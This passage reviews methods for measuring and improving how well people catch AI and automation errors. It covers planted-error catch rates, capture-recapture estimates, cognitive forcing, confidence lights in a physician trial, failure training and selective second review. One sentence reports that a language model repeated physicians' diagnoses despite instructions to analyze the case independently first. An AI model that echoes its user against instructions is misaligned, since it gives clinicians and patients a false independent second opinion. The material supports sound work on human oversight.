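Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, define joint activity testing as measuring how well people and machines perform together as the challenge increases, which should help testers anticipate situations they did not test. They advise reporting the results separately for cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly. They also warn against only patching the failures a test reveals, because no test covers everything and people will still need to recover from the failures that remain. They admit that such tests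 are slow and expensive and take expertise to plan.

### Planted errors

To measure a catch rate, testers have to know how many errors there were. They can make sure of this by planting the errors themselves, as Ma and colleagues did with the eight defects in their documents. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With so few errors, though, luck matters a lot. For an observed rate p out of n errors, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

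[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from 50% to 69%. A hospital that plants 20 errors could notice that its reviewers miss nearly everything, but it couldn't tell a mediocre team from a good one.

The interval also applies only to errors like the planted ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The first set was so easy that the systems caught nearly everything, so Litvak made harder errors, many by deleting text. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but those figures partly reflect how hard Litvak chose to make the test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest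 systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest planted errors, and nearly every system did better as the errors became more obvious.

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a score used to decide whether to withhold an AI's answers to questions about a database. When the score relied on another AI model's judgment, it withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had produced by itself. It also withheld a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used for comparison, so on real errors it was not much better than withholding answers at random.

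That comparison with correct answers matters because a reviewer can catch more planted errors just by complaining more. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, used 90 planted mistakes to estimate how many errors an AI checker catches, and separately had people verify the 316 possible mistakes that the checker reported in the original papers.

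Teams can also use planted errors to measure how much extra checking helps. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts against companies' financial statements and could look up one line at a time. It caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, enough to check every line. The first lookup therefore caught about four times as many defects as each later one. A person's results might be quite different, but a team could measure them the same way.

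### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two separate reviews to estimate how many real errors are left in a particular document, which a catch rate from planted errors doesn't measure. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a person finds 30 errors in a report, the machine finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The machine found 20 of the person's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the errors, its 40 must be two-thirds of 60. In general,

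estimated total = (found by person × found by machine) / found by both = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60

Together they found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, that estimate could easily be off by 10 through chance alone.

The main assumption is that the person and the machine miss errors independently. It often fails because some errors are hard for both, and the machine then finds more of the person's errors than of errors in general. Write N for the real total, p and q for the shares that the person and the machine find, and φ for the correlation between their misses. The method then gives, on average, about

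N × pq / [pq + φ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))]

The estimate equals N if φ is zero, but it is too low if φ is positive, because the fraction's denominator is then larger than its numerator. The same three counts (30, 40 and 20) fit very different totals.

| Correlation between misses (φ) | Real total | Errors nobody found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.41 | 120 | 70 |
| 0.49 | 200 | 150 |

The middle value is the correlation Shi and colleagues measured between people and an AI model on the questions in their study. A team whose misses were that correlated would estimate that it had ten errors left when it had seventy, and it could not tell from the counts that the estimate was wrong.

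Errors that neither party can find are the extreme case. Litvak pooled the comments of every system, and together they covered 93 of the 100 planted errors. The other seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. More reviewers of the same kind wouldn't have revealed them. Litvak considered estimating the number of real errors by scaling up, so if systems catch 10% of errors of some type, the total is ten times the number they found. But this doesn't work for a type they never catch, because they find no errors to scale up from.

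The two lists also have to be independent and accurate. A person who has read the machine's list will repeat some of it, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. False alarms can raise the estimate. If ten of the items that only the machine reported were false alarms, the estimate should have been 30 × 30 / 20 = 45.

A team can test the method on planted errors because it knows how many there are. If it plants 100 and the overlap in reviewers' findings gives an estimate of only 75, its reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and its estimates for real work are probably too low as well.

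### What a remedy changes

Once a team knows how many errors it misses, it can try to catch more. The common remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | The person forms an answer of their own | Time, and clinging to a wrong first answer |
| Prompts to reconsider | The person thinks longer about the machine's answer | Interruptions, and rejecting right answers |
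| Displayed uncertainty | The person knows which answers to doubt | False reassurance when the machine is confidently wrong |
| Training with deliberate failures | The person expects the machine to fail | More checking, and only for failures like those in training |
| Selective second review | Someone else looks at the doubtful cases | The second person's time, and errors in the other cases |

Any method of improving error detection can help a team catch a larger share of errors and still make it less accurate, if people also overrule the machine more often when it is right.

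### Judging first and stopping to think

"Cognitive forcing" features make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports the best-known experiment on them, in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer by themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

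| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught errors, but they still did far worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting half a minute.

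Overall accuracy barely changed because people also rejected more good suggestions, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Per hundred questions, forcing gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, forcing would have gained one right answer and lost five. Forcing makes most sense where the machine is often wrong, or where its errors do much more harm than a needless override.

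In medicine, asking people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's has had mixed results. It didn't help in the heart-sound experiment, where the AI failed badly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a language model's analysis of difficult cases either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored before seeing any AI advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group.

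Physicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's analysis took 57 seconds longer per case on average than those who saw the analysis first, or 92 seconds longer once Everett and colleagues excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions. After the physicians who judged first saw the analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model alone did at least as well as either group, so the trial gave physicians few chances to catch its errors and can't show which order helps them catch more.

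In the trial mentioned earlier, the model often repeated the physician's diagnoses when it answered second, despite instructions to analyze the case independently first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the model answer before it receives the physician's.

People who make their own judgment before seeing a machine's still need to know when to reject the machine's. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their diagnosis. They corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. But when they rejected a recommendation that differed from their own diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time.

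The evidence for prompting people to question the machine's reasoning is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted flaw. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

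The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that answered the what-if question accepted the most. The assumptions group accepted significantly fewer than the what-if group, but not significantly fewer than people who had no prompt. Doing both didn't help further, and users thought the what-if question was more helpful than looking for assumptions.

An adjusted analysis by Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite. Prompting people to look for assumptions cut the odds of a correct assessment by more than half compared with no prompt. The analysis also found that people did better on the flawed drafts, although the raw figures show them doing worse. Swapping correct and incorrect assessments in the analysis would explain both reversals, but the paper doesn't mention such a mistake. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study is poor evidence for either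 prompt.

Other tests have found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

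### The nudge trial

Showing an AI's confidence could help people decide which answers to doubt, sparing them the effort of doubting everything, but the evidence is mixed. In the meal experiment, a note about the AI's confidence did no better than the explanation alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displayed confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Either result is possible because the display can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

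*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomized trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a colored light and a confidence rating that came only partly from ChatGPT.

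According to the trial's registration, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, averaged over all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 15 points on those, but some of it may have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so either could account for most of the gain.

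A red light gives the physician new evidence about the case, because it means that other models' outputs cast doubt on the recommendation. The researchers call the signals a nudge, which suggests a reminder to think carefully, but a red light is closer to a second opinion.

The planted errors probably made that second opinion look better than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and it was likely to catch an error that researchers had written into its advice. It would be much less likely to flag its own mistake, and the other two models might make the same mistake. The physician would then see a wrong recommendation with an orange or green light, and might trust it more than one with no light. A hospital could check for this by counting how often the light is green on the model's real errors.

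### Training with deliberate failures

Warning people that a machine can fail does less than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis and repair. All the students were warned that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

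When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. At the second missed fault, the second group's figure was still 18%, but the first group's had fallen to 22%, apparently because those students had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

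The lesson didn't carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end, the aid correctly raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found the opposite. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more but didn't make them watch more closely when the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that people should catch.

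The students who had seen failures also looked up about a third more information while the aid reported no fault (19 requests a minute instead of 14). Their lower miss rate required this extra checking, and people with other urgent work might not be able to keep it up for long.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave both groups a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. The early failure made students check slightly more of the relevant data, 97% instead of 92%, but they didn't take significantly longer.

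Checking more data can't prevent every such error. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the data that contradicted it, so a log of what they opened would have shown a complete check. Most of these five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but these experiments suggest that training can reduce it, at least when people are tested the same day on the same kind of failure. Explaining a machine's weak points is less reliable than either experiment might suggest. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people who learned a language model's failure patterns became better at predicting its failures in ten subject areas but worse in four. Training can also make failures seem more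 common than they are. Someone who has watched a machine fail on two cases in ten may override it too often if it really fails on one in a hundred.

### Selective second review

A second person can check only the cases that look doubtful, which takes much less work than checking everything twice. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the second person checks a case whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This raised overall accuracy but caught fewer of the AI's errors. Any such method depends on how it selects cases, because errors in the cases it doesn't select go uncorrected.

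*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of reviewing cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance program. In one, staff reviewed only the cases that an AI had flagged. In the other, they also did some ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases. If the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors with flags alone and 27 with the combination. With a less sensitive AI, the figures were 17 and 25, so the combination with the weaker AI did better than flags alone with the stronger one. The simulation's rates are assumptions, but the reason for the result is general. Making an AI more sensitive to the kinds of error it can detect doesn't help it flag other kinds.

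A team that reviews only disagreements can find some of the errors that the person and the machine share by also reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agree. The pair from earlier with an error correlation of 0.41 agree on 894 of 1,000 cases, and 47 of those answers are wrong. A careful reviewer who checks 100 of the agreed cases at random will find about five errors. That isn't many for the effort, but reviewing only disagreements would have found none of them. The estimate is also rough, because five errors in 100 cases is compatible with anything from about 20 to 100 wrong answers among the 894.
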